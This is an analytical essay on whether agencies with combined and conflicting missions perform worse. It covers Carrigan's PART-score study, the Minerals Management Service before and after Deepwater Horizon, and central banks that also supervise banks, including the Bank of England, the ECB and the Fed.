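Between 2002 and 2008 the George W. Bush administration rated nearly every federal programme with a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool. Examiners at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, worked with each agency to score a programme's purpose, planning, management and results. Carrigan used only the results section, which made up half of the overall grade and measured on a scale from 0 to 100 how far a programme had met its goals. He matched 1,062 programmes to agencies, often by searching government websites because OMB had recorded only the department. He then averaged each agency's scores, giving more weight to programmes that spent more.

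OMB and the agencies had also labelled each programme by type, such as regulation, grants, loans, research or services that federal employees provide directly. Carrigan counted an agency as combined if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another type. This group is much wider than the set of agencies that both promote and police an industry. It includes an agency that writes rules and hands out research grants, even if the two jobs never conflict.

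| Type of agency | Number | Average results score | Staff who strongly agree that they know how their work relates to the agency's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Regulation and another function | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

Carrigan turned the dissertation into a book of the same name, *Structured to Fail?* (2017). A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts the combined regulators' scores 32 per cent below those of other regulators and 17 per cent below those of non-regulators. The dissertation's averages show that the reviewer calculated these percentages from the wrong base. Other regulators averaged 63.3, which is 32 per cent higher than the combined regulators' 47.9, but 47.9 is only 24 per cent lower than 63.3. The correct gap with non-regulators is 15 per cent. The comparison with other regulators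 also rests on just 11 agencies, whose average could easily be off by a dozen points.

To allow for other differences between agencies, Carrigan estimated this equation:

score = constant + b × combined + c × political leaning + d × log of funding + error

"Combined" is 1 for a combined regulator and 0 for any other agency. Political leaning comes from a survey in which academics, journalists and think-tank staff placed agencies on a scale from liberal to conservative. The estimate of b was −9.5, so a combined regulator scored on average 9.5 points lower than an agency with similar politics and funding. Carrigan then dropped political leaning and compared agencies only with others in the same department, and b was still −9.5. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with a true penalty anywhere from about 2 to 17 points. The equation explains only about 11 per cent of the variation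 in scores, so most of that variation had nothing to do with combining.

### What the scores can and cannot measure

The executive branch rated its own programmes, and its politics may have affected the scores. Conservative agencies scored higher, and a difference in leaning as large as the one between the Labor and Interior departments went with a gap of about 11 points, slightly more than the penalty for combining roles. Those agencies may have been better run, but Bush's appointees headed the office that did the rating. Carrigan's controls remove this kind of bias unless the examiners were also harsher on combined agencies than on others with the same politics, and nothing suggests that they were.

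A more serious problem for safety is that examiners measured each programme against goals that the agency had helped to set. A regulator that chose easy goals and met them would score well, perhaps until a disaster.

This matters for one of Carrigan's most surprising results, that combined agencies scored nearly the same on their regulatory programmes (49.0) as on their others (48.2). Critics of combined mandates expect regulation to lose out to the other job, as in the multitask model, and Carrigan takes the similar scores as evidence against that account. But the ratings might have missed neglect, because an agency that had quietly lowered its safety goals would not have scored any worse.

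It is also unclear whether regulation is an especially bad function to combine with others. Carrigan ran the same test on agencies that mixed other types of programme. Those that combined direct federal services with something else scored 11 points lower, the only other statistically significant difference. The estimated gaps for agencies that mixed loans or block grants with other work were 7 to 8 points, not far from the 9.5 for regulators, but there were too few agencies of each kind to tell whether those gaps are real.

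The main reason not to treat the 9.5 points as what an agency would gain from a split is that legislatures do not assign functions at random. Suppose Congress combines two jobs only when they are hard to do separately. With invented numbers, such a pair would score 40 in two agencies and 48 in one, while a simple job would score 57 in its own agency. A researcher comparing the 48 with the 57 would find a 9-point penalty for combining, although combining had raised the score by 8.

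Carrigan answers a related objection, that poor performance might lead politicians to change an agency's structure. He points out that if Congress tended to break up the worst combined agencies, the better ones would remain in the data, and the true penalty would be larger than his estimate. That is a fair reply, but it does not address the problem of entangled jobs, which he himself believes are part of the explanation.

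### Do the staff know what they are for?

Researchers in public administration usually blame *goal ambiguity*, or uncertainty among staff about what their agency is trying to achieve and which aim comes first. Carrigan measured it using the share of an agency's staff who strongly agreed with the statement "I know how my work relates to the agency's goals and priorities." The data came from a survey of federal employees in 2006 and 2008, which drew more than 200,000 replies each time.

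Agencies with clearer goals scored higher. A rise of 7 percentage points in that share, a typical difference between agencies, went with about 4 more points on the results score. Combined regulators also had slightly less clear goals than the others, as the table shows. But when Carrigan added the survey measure to his equation, their shortfall in the results score fell only from 9.5 points to 8.2, so ambiguity accounted for about 14 per cent of it. Ambiguity accounted for none of the shortfall when he compared agencies within the same department.

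A rough measure of something tends to explain less than the thing itself would, so Carrigan tried two others. Using every answer on the survey's scale, not just "strongly agree", raised the share of the gap explained to about 19 per cent. Averaging the answer with two questions about whether managers communicate and review goals lowered it to about 9 per cent. Most of the gap remained unexplained in both cases.

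This result counts against the idea that combined agencies fail because their staff are confused, but not against the incentive argument, because the official in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model knows which task brings rewards.

A later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan 2018), comes closer to the conflict between promotion and safety. It found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or firms. Staff in that position were less sure of their agency's priorities, which helped to explain the poor results. This suggests that an agency can take on several jobs fairly safely if they concern different groups, and that Congress should worry most when an agency inspects the same firms it helps. Carrigan adds that ranking the goals or separating the missions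 inside the agency may cause it to neglect some goals or coordinate poorly.

### Conflicting goals, connected tasks

If confusion explains so little, something else must be lowering the scores. Carrigan suggests that researchers have mixed up goals with tasks. Tasks can need close coordination even when the goals behind them conflict. Selling drilling rights and preventing spills are conflicting goals, but the people who decide where to sell leases and the people who regulate the wells need the same geological studies, and each group's decisions affect the other's work.

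His formal model shows how politicians might choose between one agency and two. Combining the goals in one agency makes the tasks easier to coordinate but leaves officials less sure what to aim for. The better arrangement depends on the size of each effect, how much the politicians value each goal, and whether outside events help or hurt both goals together. A rise in the oil price, for instance, makes leases more valuable but may also attract less experienced offshore drillers.

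Most models of this kind assume that officials and politicians want different things. In Carrigan's model, officials use their expertise entirely on the politicians' behalf, but they still fall short because no structure gives them both clarity and coordination. This helps explain his statistics. Separating an agency's functions internally may remove the confusion that the survey measures but still leave the agency performing badly, because the separation also blocks coordination.

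The model shows which considerations favour a single agency, but not how large they are in any real case. It also assumes that officials are loyal, so it leaves out cases like the MMS, where some inspectors went hunting with the people they inspected.

### Why the Interior Department built the MMS

Before 1982, two Interior Department agencies managed offshore oil. The Bureau of Land Management prepared and held the lease sales, and the US Geological Survey supervised the leases and collected the royalties, the government's share of the value of the oil. The two agencies argued over jurisdiction and built up backlogs. The Geological Survey was a scientific body with 11 regional offices and little interest in accounting. In 1982, an independent commission under David Linowes reported that the Survey was losing the government several hundred million dollars a year, partly because companies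 took oil from the field without reporting it.

Interior Secretary James Watt created the MMS that January and soon gave it all the offshore work, along with royalty collection on land and at sea. The House Appropriations Committee approved, saying that the old division had often caused "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". Congress and its auditors wanted to combine the offshore functions for much the same reason that reformers later wanted to separate them, which was that they had just seen the existing structure fail.

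The MMS had two main parts. The revenue side worked mostly in Lakewood, Colorado. The offshore side, which assessed oil fields, sold leases and regulated drilling, was concentrated in Louisiana.

### Deepwater Horizon and the official diagnosis

On 20 April 2010 gas escaped from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers. The well released an estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil before engineers sealed it. On 19 May Ken Salazar, the Secretary of the Interior, announced that he would break up the MMS because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions": enforcement, energy development and revenue collection.

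Critics had a good deal of evidence that the agency was too close to the industry. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that staff in a revenue programme in Colorado had accepted meals, trips and golf outings from oil companies, and that two of them had sexual relationships with industry contacts. Another report, released a month after the blowout, described inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, who took gifts from operators and went hunting and fishing with them until about 2007. Scientists at the MMS told reporters that managers had overruled them when they warned of environmental risks. In 1991 the agency began talks on requiring companies to have safety management systems, but it kept the resulting industry standard voluntary for as long as the agency existed.

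Salazar argued that an agency that sells leases and collects money from production will hesitate to restrict it. He moved the revenue staff to a new Office of Natural Resources Revenue in October 2010. A year later he divided the offshore staff between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which plans and sells leases, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which regulates drilling.

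### Carrigan's rebuttal

Carrigan finds the revenue part of this explanation hard to believe, because the people who collected the money hardly dealt with the people who inspected the rigs. In September 2008, 56 per cent of the agency's accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and 0.4 per cent in Louisiana, compared with 5 per cent and 69 per cent of its engineers and investigators. The revenue side hired accountants, while the offshore side hired engineers, geologists and biologists, and their computer systems were only partly linked. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported in 2008 that when oil companies corrected their production figures, the offshore staff did not pass the corrections on to the royalty staff. If the offshore staff had been focused on raising revenue, they would presumably have done so.

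The order in which the department carried out the breakup supports him. It could move the revenue staff in under five months because they were already "largely intact" as a unit. Separating leasing from safety took until October 2011 because the same people and studies served both.

Critics also objected that Congress let the MMS keep some of the rent from leases to pay for its offshore work. But companies paid that rent only on leases that were not yet producing, and Congress fixed in advance how much the agency could keep. An official who wanted to protect the income would have delayed drilling rather than sped it up.

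Congress mostly complained about royalties. From 1986 to 2009, 34 GAO reports dealt mainly with the revenue side and only seven with the offshore side. Carrigan reasons that if safety staff had been sacrificing their work to help collect revenue, we would expect the revenue side to have been doing well, but it was the side in trouble.

Carrigan takes the conflict between leasing and safety more seriously, because the two groups did work side by side. He accepts that this made it possible for one goal to crowd out the other, but he thinks outside pressure decided which goal prevailed. Until the early 1990s Congress and the first President Bush were cautious about offshore drilling, particularly after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989, and they closed large areas to it. Between 1983 and 1996 the regulatory budget shrank by about 2 per cent a year after inflation, compared with 6 per cent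 for leasing and environmental work and 7 per cent for assessing oil fields.

In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many new deep-water leases in the Gulf. The average depth of oil production there had been increasing by less than four feet a month, but over the next five years it increased by almost 18 feet a month. After 1996 the budgets for leasing and for assessing oil fields grew faster than the budget for regulation. MMS officials discussed offshore regulation at 21 congressional hearings between 1982 and 1993, but at only two from 1994 to 2009.

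Public opinion was shifting in the same direction. In 2009, for the first time since Gallup began asking in 1984, more Americans put economic growth ahead of environmental protection than the reverse. President Obama announced an expansion of offshore drilling three weeks before the blowout and said that "oil rigs today generally don't cause spills." Past spill figures seemed to support him. Offshore operations had spilled almost 380,000 barrels from 1965 to 1970 and about 10,000 from 1992 to 1997.

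### Where the structure still mattered

Carrigan's evidence about offices and computer systems concerns ordinary staff, and he concedes that it does not rule out a conflict at the top. One director was responsible for revenue, leasing and safety. The national commission that investigated the spill noted in 2011 that nobody who had led the MMS had significant training or experience in petroleum engineering. Directors heard from Congress about royalties every few months and almost never about blowouts, so they had an obvious reason to focus on royalties.

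Carrigan treats Congress's silence about safety as a sign that Congress was satisfied with the offshore side's work. But Congress might have been just as quiet if the agency had been neglecting safety, because missing money shows up in an audit, while a badly designed well may go unnoticed for years. The low spill figures are weak evidence for the same reason, as Carrigan himself says.

The budget figures also suggest that combining functions can take money from one to fund another, a problem separate from confused or corrupt inspectors. When Congress wanted to fix royalty collection, it seems to have taken part of the money from the offshore budget. Real spending on revenue collection rose 37 per cent from 1983 to 1992. Real offshore spending fell 38 per cent over the 15 years to 1997, including a 24 per cent cut to regulation, and offshore staff dropped from almost 1,100 to 853. Before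 Congress let the agency use rent more broadly in 1997, each extra $1 million for revenue collection was associated with about $2 million less for offshore work. There are only 27 yearly figures, and the two budgets could have moved in opposite directions for unrelated reasons. Still, if the two functions had been in different agencies, a committee angry about royalties would have had less reason to look to the offshore budget for money.

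Political pressure and agency structure are also more closely linked as explanations than Carrigan suggests. Presidents and Congress wanted more oil, and they could ask a single agency, the MMS, whose managers could respond by selling more leases and reviewing them faster. A separate safety bureau would have faced the same pressure, but politicians would have had to openly ask it to relax its rules or openly cut its budget.

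It is doubtful that this would have changed much at the Macondo well. The crew misread a pressure test that should have shown them the well was not sealed, and MMS rules neither required such a test nor specified how to judge the result. The agency had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. A safety-only bureau with the same budget and shortage of engineers could easily have had the same gap in its rules. The companies had also made a series of poor decisions about the well when no inspector was present.

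### After the split

The new structure coincided with stricter rules, but it did not cause all of them. The industry's safety management standard became compulsory in October 2010, a year before the safety staff had their own bureau. The department was acting amid a national scandal, which would probably have been enough to bring stricter rules without the new structure. Congress also paid for more inspectors.

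The safety bureau's record since then has been mixed. In 2016 GAO reported that the bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses and that it was still using investigation procedures from before the spill. That year the bureau issued a major well control rule covering the equipment that failed at Macondo. It loosened the rule in 2019, after President Trump ordered a review to encourage offshore production, and restored some of the requirements in 2023 under President Biden. The bureau's only mission throughout was safety and environmental enforcement, so these changes support Carrigan's view that elected politicians largely decide how strict an offshore regulator will be.

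No blowout on the scale of Deepwater Horizon has happened in American waters since 2010, but none had happened in the decades before it either, so this is weak evidence that the split worked.

Carrigan warned that separating leasing from regulation would bring back the coordination problems of the years before 1982. Removing old wells and platforms partly tests this, because it involves both bureaus. The leasing bureau decides how much money companies must set aside for removal, and the safety bureau has to make them do it. GAO found in 2024 that more than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms in the Gulf were overdue for removal. The leasing bureau held about $3.5 billion in financial guarantees against total clean-up costs of $40 billion to $70 billion. But the MMS had also let old equipment pile up, and companies have a strong reason to put off an expensive job whoever regulates them.

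Ryan Zinke, Trump's first Secretary of the Interior, considered reuniting the two offshore bureaus in 2017, but they remained separate while he was in office. The case for a merger is much the same as in 1982: the same geological and environmental studies serve both leasing and safety. A merger would also again make one chief responsible for both how much oil the country produces and how safely companies drill for it.

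## Keeping the functions together: monetary policy and bank supervision

Many central banks still have a single chief with two jobs, as the old MMS did. They set monetary policy, steering interest rates to keep prices stable, and also supervise commercial banks. In *Is Bank Supervision Central to Central Banking?*, Peek, Rosengren and Tootell (1999) estimated that about three-quarters of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, gave their central banks all or part of the responsibility for supervision. Some governments have moved supervision out of the central bank and later moved it back, so economists can compare the two arrangements.

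### What a central bank does

The Federal Reserve interprets its duty to keep prices stable as keeping inflation at 2 per cent a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monetary Policy and the Federal Reserve*. Its main tool is a target for the rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. When the Fed raises that rate, mortgages and business loans become more expensive, people borrow and spend less, and prices rise more slowly. The Fed announces each decision, and anyone can check the inflation figures every month.

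Bank supervision is mostly confidential. Examiners study a bank's loans, managers and *capital*, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. They can order the bank to raise more capital or stop risky lending. Governments supervise banks this closely because one failure can spread. Banks owe each other money, and depositors elsewhere may panic.

A central bank is also the *lender of last resort*, which lends to a bank that suddenly cannot get cash elsewhere. This job is older than supervision. Goodhart and Schoenmaker (1993), in *Institutional Separation Between Supervisory and Monetary Agencies*, recount that the Bank of England led the rescue of Baring Brothers in 1890, but Britain had no formal system for supervising banks until 1979.

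### How higher rates weaken banks

Suppose a bank owns $100 of ten-year bonds that pay 2 per cent a year. It bought them with $92 of deposits and $8 of its shareholders' money. If the central bank raises interest rates to fight inflation and new ten-year bonds pay 3 per cent, a buyer will pay only about $91.50 for the bank's bonds. The loss of $8.50 is more than the shareholders' $8, so the bank could not repay every depositor if it had to sell.

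The bank does not have to sell its bonds as long as its depositors stay. It earns $2 a year on the bonds. If depositors accept 1 per cent interest, it pays them 92 cents. If they demand 3 per cent, it pays them $2.76 and loses money every year until the bonds mature. Higher rates also make it harder for the bank's borrowers to repay.

A central bank that supervises banks as well as controlling inflation can go wrong in two ways when a rate rise would hurt a weak bank. It can put off the rise, which leaves everyone with higher inflation. Or it can raise rates and go easy on the bank, perhaps by giving it longer to find new capital, which leaves depositors, the insurance fund or taxpayers with a larger bill if the bank fails anyway. Officials may do either to avoid blame for a failure, but they may also have a good reason, because a wave of bank failures can cause a recession.

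Economists suspect delay in several cases. Many believe that in 1982 Paul Volcker, the Fed's chairman, came under pressure to drop a policy that had made interest rates high and unstable, because it was endangering large American banks and the developing countries that owed them money. Goodhart and Schoenmaker also mention a rumour about Britain's decision to stop defending the pound's fixed exchange rate in September 1992. A minor reason was said to be the fear that interest rates of 15 per cent might ruin some financial firms in London.

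Defending a currency can require far higher rates than that. If traders see a 25 per cent chance that a currency will lose 10 per cent of its value within a week, they expect to lose 2.5 per cent by holding it. They would need an annual interest rate of about 130 per cent to offset that loss. Overnight rates reached 500 per cent in some of the countries that resisted such attacks in 1992.

None of these cases proves that concern for banks changed a decision, because the argument usually takes place inside the central bank. Goodhart and Schoenmaker judged that in Britain, where ministers then set interest rates, political pressure had distorted policy far more than worry about banks had. They also doubted that supervisors and monetary economists always have different aims. A supervisor who opposes a rate rise may think that bank failures do more damage to the economy than the monetary economists'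 models allow.

The danger also varies between countries. It is greatest where banks borrow in competitive wholesale markets from lenders who demand the current rate at once, and smallest where banks rely on households that leave their savings in the same account for years. Germany had the strongest tradition of separating the functions, but in the early 1990s a conflict was less likely there than almost anywhere else because its banks were powerful.

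### The case for one institution

Under the traditional rule for emergency lending, a central bank should help a bank that is short of cash but still solvent, meaning its assets are worth more than its debts. Goodhart and Schoenmaker argue that this distinction seldom holds in practice. A bank that lenders believe is solvent can borrow in the market, so lenders usually doubt the solvency of a bank that has to ask the central bank. The central bank may have only hours to decide, and it will decide better if its own examiners already know the bank.

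A separate supervisor could share what it knows with the central bank, but the two would have to cooperate at a bad time, in the middle of a crisis. In one Danish case, the central bank lent to a troubled bank and the supervisory agency then closed it, apparently without consulting the central bank. Even with the functions split, the central bank would still be involved in rescues, because no one else can supply large amounts of cash at once.

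Goodhart and Schoenmaker compared how authorities in 22 countries dealt with 90 failing banks, mostly in the 1980s and early 1990s. In 31 of these cases the central bank was also the supervisor.

| What happened | Central bank also supervised (31 cases) | Separate supervisor (59 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities liquidated the bank | 10 (32%) | 18 (31%) |
| Another bank took it over | 16 (52%) | 24 (41%) |
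| Government money helped pay | 3 (10%) | 17 (29%) |
| Central bank money helped pay | 5 (16%) | 20 (34%) |
| Other banks' money helped pay | 10 (32%) | 13 (22%) |

Central banks that also supervised banks let failing banks close about as often as separate supervisors did, though critics might expect them to rescue too many. They also relied less on taxpayers to fund rescues. One explanation is that a central bank with supervisory power could persuade other banks to share the cost. Goodhart and Schoenmaker doubted that this would last, because competition was making banks less willing to save their rivals. The Bank of England had great trouble getting others to share the cost of rescuing Johnson Matthey Bankers in 1984.

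The sample is small and not random. The cases came mainly from press reports and a rating agency, which would miss most small failures, and several came from the same national crisis. Goodhart and Schoenmaker (1995), in *Should the Functions of Monetary Policy and Banking Supervision Be Separated?*, extended the survey to 104 failures. Ioannidou (2003), in *Does Monetary Policy Affect the Central Bank's Role in Bank Supervision?*, reports that the extended survey found fewer failures on average in countries whose central banks took part in supervision. Fewer failures alone do not make those countries better off, since propping up bad banks also has a cost.

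The 1995 article concluded that governments' growing use of public money for bank rescues strengthened the case for a separate supervisor under the government. If taxpayers bear the losses, ministers will want a say in preventing them. The article also concluded that completely separating supervision from monetary policy would be hard.

### Do supervisors' secrets improve forecasts?

Peek and colleagues looked for a benefit of combining the functions that had little to do with crises. Examiners gave each American bank a confidential rating from 1 to 5 for its capital, assets, management, earnings and liquidity, and a 5 meant that the bank would probably fail. The researchers took the share of all bank assets held by banks rated 5 and tested whether it could have improved forecasts of unemployment and inflation. They used forecasts from three commercial or university forecasters and from the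 Fed's own staff, and estimated

actual value = a₀ + a₁ × forecast + a₂ × share + a₃ × share × (1 if the forecast is the Fed's) + error

If the forecasters had already known everything useful in the ratings, a₂ would be zero. If the Fed's staff alone had used the ratings, a₃ would cancel out a₂ in the Fed's forecasts.

The ratings contained information the forecasters had missed. When the share rose by 1 percentage point, unemployment a year later was on average more than a quarter of a point higher than forecast, and inflation was 1.33 points lower. Adding public information about banks' health did not remove the effect. The Fed's staff did no better than the private forecasters, since most of the staff had no access to the ratings.

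The officials who set interest rates did have access to the ratings, which seem to have affected their votes between 1978 and 1994. As the share rose from 0.3 to 1.9 per cent, the probability that a member of the Fed's policy committee would vote to raise rates fell from nearly 40 per cent to under 10, and the probability of a vote to cut them rose from under 5 per cent to 23.

Critics of letting central banks supervise banks would predict the same votes, because a committee that wanted to protect its banks would also lower rates when they were in trouble. Peek and colleagues think the committee was using good information, since unemployment turned out higher and inflation lower than forecast. Their results support cutting rates but cannot show that the cuts were the right size, so part of the cuts could have been meant to protect banks. All three researchers had ties to the Federal Reserve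 Bank of Boston, which had a stake in the answer.

The effect on forecasts also looks smaller in a later test. Ioannidou describes work by Feldman and colleagues (2003), who checked whether the ratings would have helped forecasters who had only the data available at the time. The ratings did not improve inflation forecasts and improved unemployment forecasts by at most 0.17 percentage points. Using them would have brought the Fed's interest rate only 0.04 to 0.12 points closer to the ideal one.

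Another agency could collect the data and send them to the central bank, but Peek and colleagues argue that the central bank would still have to know how to read them. For example, supervisors may have been reluctant to give the largest banks a 5. When the researchers added large banks rated 4 to their equation, those ratings also helped to predict errors in the inflation forecasts, though not in the unemployment forecasts. Someone with only a summary table would not have known that a large bank rated 4 might have deserved a 5. That is a reason for the central bank to employ experienced examiners, but it could perhaps do so without having the power to give banks orders.

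### Does the Fed go easy on banks when it raises rates?

Ioannidou tested for the opposite influence, from monetary policy to supervision. The United States provides a useful comparison because three federal agencies do the same kind of bank supervision, but only the Fed sets interest rates. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with a national charter. The Fed supervises state-chartered banks that join the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises the other state-chartered banks.

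She collected all 1,013 orders and written agreements that the agencies imposed on financially troubled banks between 1990 and 1998. For each bank and quarter, she estimated the probability of such an action from the bank's finances, its size, the state of the economy and the Fed's interest rate. She let the effect of the interest rate differ between the agencies.

When the Fed raised rates, it became less likely to act against a weak bank. The estimated coefficient on the interest rate was −0.0728 for the Fed, compared with −0.0048 for the OCC and −0.004 for the FDIC, both too close to zero to matter. If a bank has a 1 per cent chance of facing a Fed action in a given quarter, a one-point rate rise lowers that chance to about 0.8 per cent. Growth and unemployment affected all three agencies, so the interest rate effect probably did not just reflect the business cycle.

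Ioannidou suggests that the Fed may have been compensating banks for the pressure of higher rates, either to protect its reputation or to prevent failures from spreading. Her data do not support Goodhart and Schoenmaker's earlier idea that a central bank might instead use strict supervision to reinforce tight money.

The control group makes this study more convincing than the comparisons between countries, but it covers only one business cycle. About 86 per cent of the agencies' actions date from 1990 to 1993, when the Fed was mostly cutting rates, so only about 140 come from the five years that include the main rise in rates. Formal orders are also a small part of supervision, and the Fed could have been putting pressure on weak banks privately. Ioannidou says her result cannot settle whether to separate the functions, because that depends on all the other effects as well.

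### Inflation

If central banks that supervise banks tolerate inflation to protect them, countries that combine the two functions should have higher inflation. Early comparisons found that they did. But Goodhart and Schoenmaker, who made one of these comparisons, pointed out that central banks may have focused more on supervision where the finance ministry controlled interest rates. Political control over interest rates could then explain the higher inflation.

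The political scientists Mark Copelovitch and David Singer (2008) studied 23 industrial countries from 1975 to 1999 and also found significantly higher inflation where the central bank regulated banks. The size of the effect depended on the exchange rate system and on how large the banking sector was. This fits the theory, because a country that has tied its currency to another has little freedom to set interest rates for the benefit of its banks, and a central bank with a small banking sector has less reason to do so.

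Gabriel, Lazopoulos and Lima disagree in *Central banks as bank supervisors*. They studied 25 OECD countries from 1960 to 2018 and found that separating monetary policy from bank supervision had no significant effect on the level or variability of inflation. Their method lets each country respond differently and allows for shocks that hit many countries at once. Inflation targets and deposit insurance were associated with lower inflation. Ampudia, Beck, Beyer and colleagues (2019), in the European Central Bank working paper *The architecture of supervision*, also found no more inflation or financial instability under combined structures, though Gabriel and colleagues say this result depends on how the test is set up.

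The newer study has better methods and more data, but only eight of its 25 countries ever changed their arrangement, and the others provide little evidence about what a change would do. The study could therefore have missed a small effect. Both studies may also be right about their own periods. Since the 1990s most rich countries have given their central banks a public inflation target and independence from ministers, and a central bank that misses its target for the sake of its banks has to explain itself.

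Ioannidou's finding and the newer work on inflation together suggest that any damage from combining the functions now falls mainly on supervision. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this, because the inflation rate is public but hardly any outsiders can see how strictly an examiner treats a weak bank.

### Britain splits the functions and reunites them

In May 1997 the new Labour government gave the Bank of England control over interest rates, and two weeks later it announced that the Bank would no longer supervise banks. In his speech *Recent Developments in Central Banking*, Goodhart (1999), then a member of the committee that set the rates, listed both changes among the most abrupt of the time. Supervision moved in 1998 to the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which oversaw the whole financial industry.

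According to Copelovitch and Singer, the government acted partly because it wanted interest rates set without a bias towards protecting banks. The Bank's reputation had also suffered from the collapse of two banks it supervised, BCCI in 1991 and Barings in 1995. Goodhart and Schoenmaker had noticed in 1993 that officials at the Bank were beginning to view the loss of supervision with something like relief. Even so, the governor, Eddie George, reportedly came close to resigning because ministers had not consulted him.

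After the split, the FSA had the most detailed knowledge of each bank but no money to lend. The Bank could lend but now kept its distance from individual banks, as Goodhart later explained. The Treasury also had an interest, because taxpayers would bear any losses.

All three had to act together in the summer of 2007, when the mortgage lender Northern Rock could no longer borrow in the wholesale markets that supplied most of its money. The Bank was reluctant to lend for fear of encouraging other banks to take risks. On 13 September the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked for emergency help, and the next morning its customers queued to take out their savings, the first such run on a British bank in well over a century. The run stopped only when the government guaranteed the deposits.

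The split made the response slower and more confused, but it cannot explain why Northern Rock was so fragile. The FSA admitted in 2008 that it had supervised the bank badly. The Fed had kept its supervisory role, yet several of the largest US banking groups still needed government money in autumn 2008.

Parliament abolished the FSA in April 2013 and returned bank supervision to the Bank, in a new Prudential Regulation Authority. A separate body took over customer protection. The Bank now has one committee for interest rates, one for risks to the financial system as a whole and, since 2017, one for supervising individual firms. The governor chairs all three, some deputies sit on more than one, and most outside members sit on only one. This overlap lets the committees share information while each keeps its own objective, much as Tucker recommends for agencies with several missions.

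In 2023 Parliament gave the Authority a secondary objective closer to promotion, which is to help the economy, particularly the financial industry, grow and compete internationally. Its primary objective is still the safety and soundness of the firms it supervises. In January 2025 the Authority postponed tougher capital rules by a year, until 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans as well as competitiveness and growth. The law ranks safety first, but that ranking does not determine how long the Authority may delay a safety rule.

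### The European Central Bank's wall

The ECB began in 1998 without supervisory duties, though the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 allowed some to be added later. Euro area governments used that provision after 2012, when they were trying to stop weak banks and indebted governments from weakening each other further. Some European politicians wanted monetary policy and supervision fully separated. In *Should Monetary Policy be Separated From Banking Supervision?*, a note for the European Parliament, Whelan (2012) called their arguments about conflicts of interest and reputation weak, and said the financial crisis had shifted the debate back towards central banks as supervisors.

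As a compromise, the ECB took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in November 2014 under a 2013 regulation that bars its supervisory tasks from interfering with monetary policy or being determined by it. The supervisory staff have separate reporting lines. A Supervisory Board, made up of ECB representatives and the national supervisors, prepares every supervisory decision.

The separation between monetary policy and supervision is incomplete at the top, because the European treaties make the Governing Council, which sets interest rates, the ECB's highest decision-making body. The regulation therefore limits the Council to a veto, so it cannot easily write its own decisions on banks. A draft decision takes effect unless the Council objects within ten working days. If national supervisors dispute an objection, it goes to a mediation panel.

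The ECB's researchers see a benefit in this hybrid because supervisors' information can help the central bank set interest rates and lend in emergencies. Strict separation would remove the conflict between the two functions but also block that information, so the rules allow supervisors and monetary economists to share some data under controls. Outsiders can read the rules but cannot check how much each side learns from the other.

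### The American debate of 2010

After the 2008 crisis, Congress considered taking bank supervision away from the Fed. In November 2009 Christopher Dodd, who chaired the Senate banking committee, proposed giving it to a single new regulator. Carrigan describes a March 2010 House hearing at which Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, and Volcker defended the existing arrangement, saying that the Fed's knowledge of banks helped it set interest rates and lend in a crisis.

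Representative Spencer Bachus argued that the Fed might be tempted to use monetary policy to protect struggling banks and so hide its own supervisory mistakes. He also cited the New York Fed's failure to stop Lehman Brothers' accounting tricks even though it had officials on site. That example is weaker than it sounds, because the Securities and Exchange Commission was Lehman's main supervisor.

The Fed kept its role as a bank supervisor. Dodd's revised bill would have limited it to supervising the largest institutions, but in May 2010, after the regional Reserve Banks lobbied against the change, the Senate voted 90 to 9 to let it keep the smaller ones too. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed that July, created a vice chairman for supervision, whom the president nominates from among the Fed's governors and the Senate confirms. It also moved consumer protection to a new bureau, which the Fed funds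 but does not direct.

Congress meant the vice chairman to protect supervision from neglect by giving it a stronger voice inside the Fed, but the post has also become the easiest way for a president to influence supervision. It stayed empty until October 2017, and since then each holder's views have tended to follow those of the president who chose them. Randal Quarles, Trump's first choice, eased the rules for all but the largest banks. Michael Barr, Biden's choice, proposed higher capital requirements. Michelle Bowman, whom Trump promoted in 2025, has begun easing them.

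The balance between an agency's priorities can shift without any change in the law. *Financial Regulatory Agency Behavior*, a 2024 law review article, used the annual reports of the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC from the 1960s to 2006 to track how often they examined banks for safety and how often for their treatment of consumers. All three agencies alternately built up and neglected their consumer work, depending on politics, banking crises and their own history. The article presents this as evidence that structure matters less to regulatory failure than reformers suppose.

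### The rate rises of 2022 and 2023

The Fed raised its main interest rate from almost zero in March 2022 to more than 4.5 per cent by February 2023. Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that the Fed supervised, had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit, so customers had good reason to leave quickly. They withdrew $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March 2023.

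Both the Fed and the ECB kept raising rates in March, which a central bank that put its banks first would not have done. The ECB raised rates by half a point on 16 March, the day after shares in the Swiss bank Credit Suisse collapsed. The Fed's committee considered a pause, then raised rates by another quarter point on 22 March. The Fed helped the banks separately, by offering them one-year loans against their bonds at face value. In the example above, a bank could have borrowed $100 against bonds worth $91.50, and so would not have had to sell them at a loss.

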